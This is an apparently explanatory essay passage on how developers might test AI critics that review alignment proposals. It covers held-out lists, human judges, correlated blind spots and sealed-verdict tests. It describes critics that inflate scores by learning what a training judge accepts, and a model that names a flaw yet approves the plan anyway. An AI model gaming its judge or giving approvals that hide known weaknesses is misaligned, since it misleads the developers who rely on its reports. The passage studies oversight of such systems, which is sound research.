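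Redwood Research suggests a related test, in which a developer trains on some types of task and checks whether the improvement carries over to others. It also thinks it might be reasonable, though somewhat risky, to train the final model on everything, including material previously held out for testing. A developer who did this with reference lists would have nothing left to measure that model with.

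An independent judge can show how much of an improvement depends on the judge used in training. Suppose a critic's recall rises from 40% to 60% according to the training judge, but only from 40% to 45% according to human experts. Most of the gain probably came from learning what the training judge accepts. A second model is a weaker check than a person, since AI reviewers overlap so much that two model judges may make the same mistakes.

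Neither check can detect a critic that has learned to imitate the field's opinions. If experts who think alike wrote both the training lists and the held-out ones, such a critic will do well on both. Adjudicating its unlisted objections shows whether it can also raise valid objections of its own.

### When the critic finds nothing

If a critic does well on private proposals, with held-out lists and human judges, a developer might want to rely on it when deciding whether a proposal is safe to use. Bowkis and colleagues call a checkable task like list matching a *training proxy* and the work the developer cares about the *true task*. In their example, the proxy is predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and the true task is designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Performance on the proxy may carry over to the true task, but nobody can measure this directly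 without a way to evaluate the true task.

A critic's claim that a proposal has a particular flaw is much easier to check than its claim that there are no serious ones. If a critic says that a debate will end before the judge can check whether a program converts its units, a person can check this against the debate's rules. If it says "I found no serious problems", a person can only check by searching for problems too. Every proposal used for scoring has weaknesses that experts have already identified, so the score never tests whether a critic is right when it reports no serious problems. Testing that would require proposals without serious flaws, and experts can't certify that any alignment proposal has none.

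The ICLR plans allow a rough test, because reviewers rated some of them highly. About 42% of the plans in *SoundnessBench* had poor ratings. Among the plans that an average model approved, about 37% had poor ratings, so its approval was very weak evidence that a plan was good. GPT-5.4 did better, with poor ratings for about 25% of the plans it approved. When the researchers told it to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, it rejected every plan. These models are from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may be better.

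In some of the wrong approvals, the model had identified the problem. One plan was for a more efficient way to process speech but included no measurement of efficiency. GPT-5.4 pointed this out and approved the plan anyway. A critic like this could score well against a reference list, because it gets credit for finding the weakness, and still give a developer bad advice about whether the weakness matters.

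Critics also do better when they know there is a flaw to find. On 896 of their harder pairs, Ebadian and colleagues told models that one of the two designs contained a flaw, and accuracy rose. It rose further when they named the type of flaw. All the models did 4 to 19 percentage points worse when they rated each design alone than when they compared the two directly. The best, Opus 5, rated the original design higher 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A developer with a new proposal has no flawless copy to compare it with and doesn't know what kind of flaw to ask about.

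Asking several critics doesn't help much if they miss the same things. Suppose each of ten critics finds 80% of serious weaknesses. If their misses are independent, the chance that all ten overlook a particular weakness is about one in ten million. But suppose there are 10% that none of them can find, and each critic finds about 89% of the rest. Each still finds 80% overall, but the chance that all ten miss a weakness is now about 10%. A developer who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a proposal contains one serious weakness should still think the chance is about 9% after ten critics find nothing.

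Recall is the same in both cases, so the developer can't use it to determine which one applies. Counting how often critics miss the same listed weaknesses gives some indication, but a weakness that the experts also missed won't be on any list. Such overlap can come from the models' shared training, but Bowkis and colleagues also point to biases that human reviewers share and assumptions built into the research itself. They add that errors can be related across a group even when no two members' errors seem related, and that the pattern can change suddenly as models become more capable.

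They also expect AI systems doing research to make mistakes that people wouldn't. For example, an AI agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. Lists of weaknesses in human proposals may not include mistakes like this, so a critic could score well on them without being able to catch the errors of the AI systems it is meant to review.

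Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks much of alignment research resembles ordinary science, where people have a decent record of judging results. He thinks AI systems could do much of that work first, then help people automate the rest safely. In a reply to a reader, he agrees that companies will face market pressure to make AI good at conceptual thinking, because ordinary science needs it too. Redwood Research adds that AI systems don't need perfect judgement. It thinks they would probably need only to match any one of four well-known safety researchers, who disagree enormously with each other, though poorer choices might make the work several times slower.

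A critic can also be useful without finding every weakness. If a model recovers 70% of the serious weaknesses in new proposals and an outside expert recovers 50%, a developer has good reason to ask the model as well. People can check each objection it raises, so its mistakes mostly just waste their time. Replacing the expert is much riskier, because the developer would then rely on the model not to miss serious weaknesses. Market pressure to fix missed objections is also weaker than the pressure to fix broken programs, since customers will notice a broken program long before anyone notices a missing objection to a safety argument.

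To test whether critics are right when they find no serious weaknesses, a developer could have them judge new proposals, keep the verdicts sealed, and count how many of the proposals they approved turn out to have a serious weakness within three years. If a critic had approved debate in 2018, this test would have exposed the mistake in 2020, when Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments. A three-year window would have missed the objection about unwanted disclosure, which took eight years to appear.
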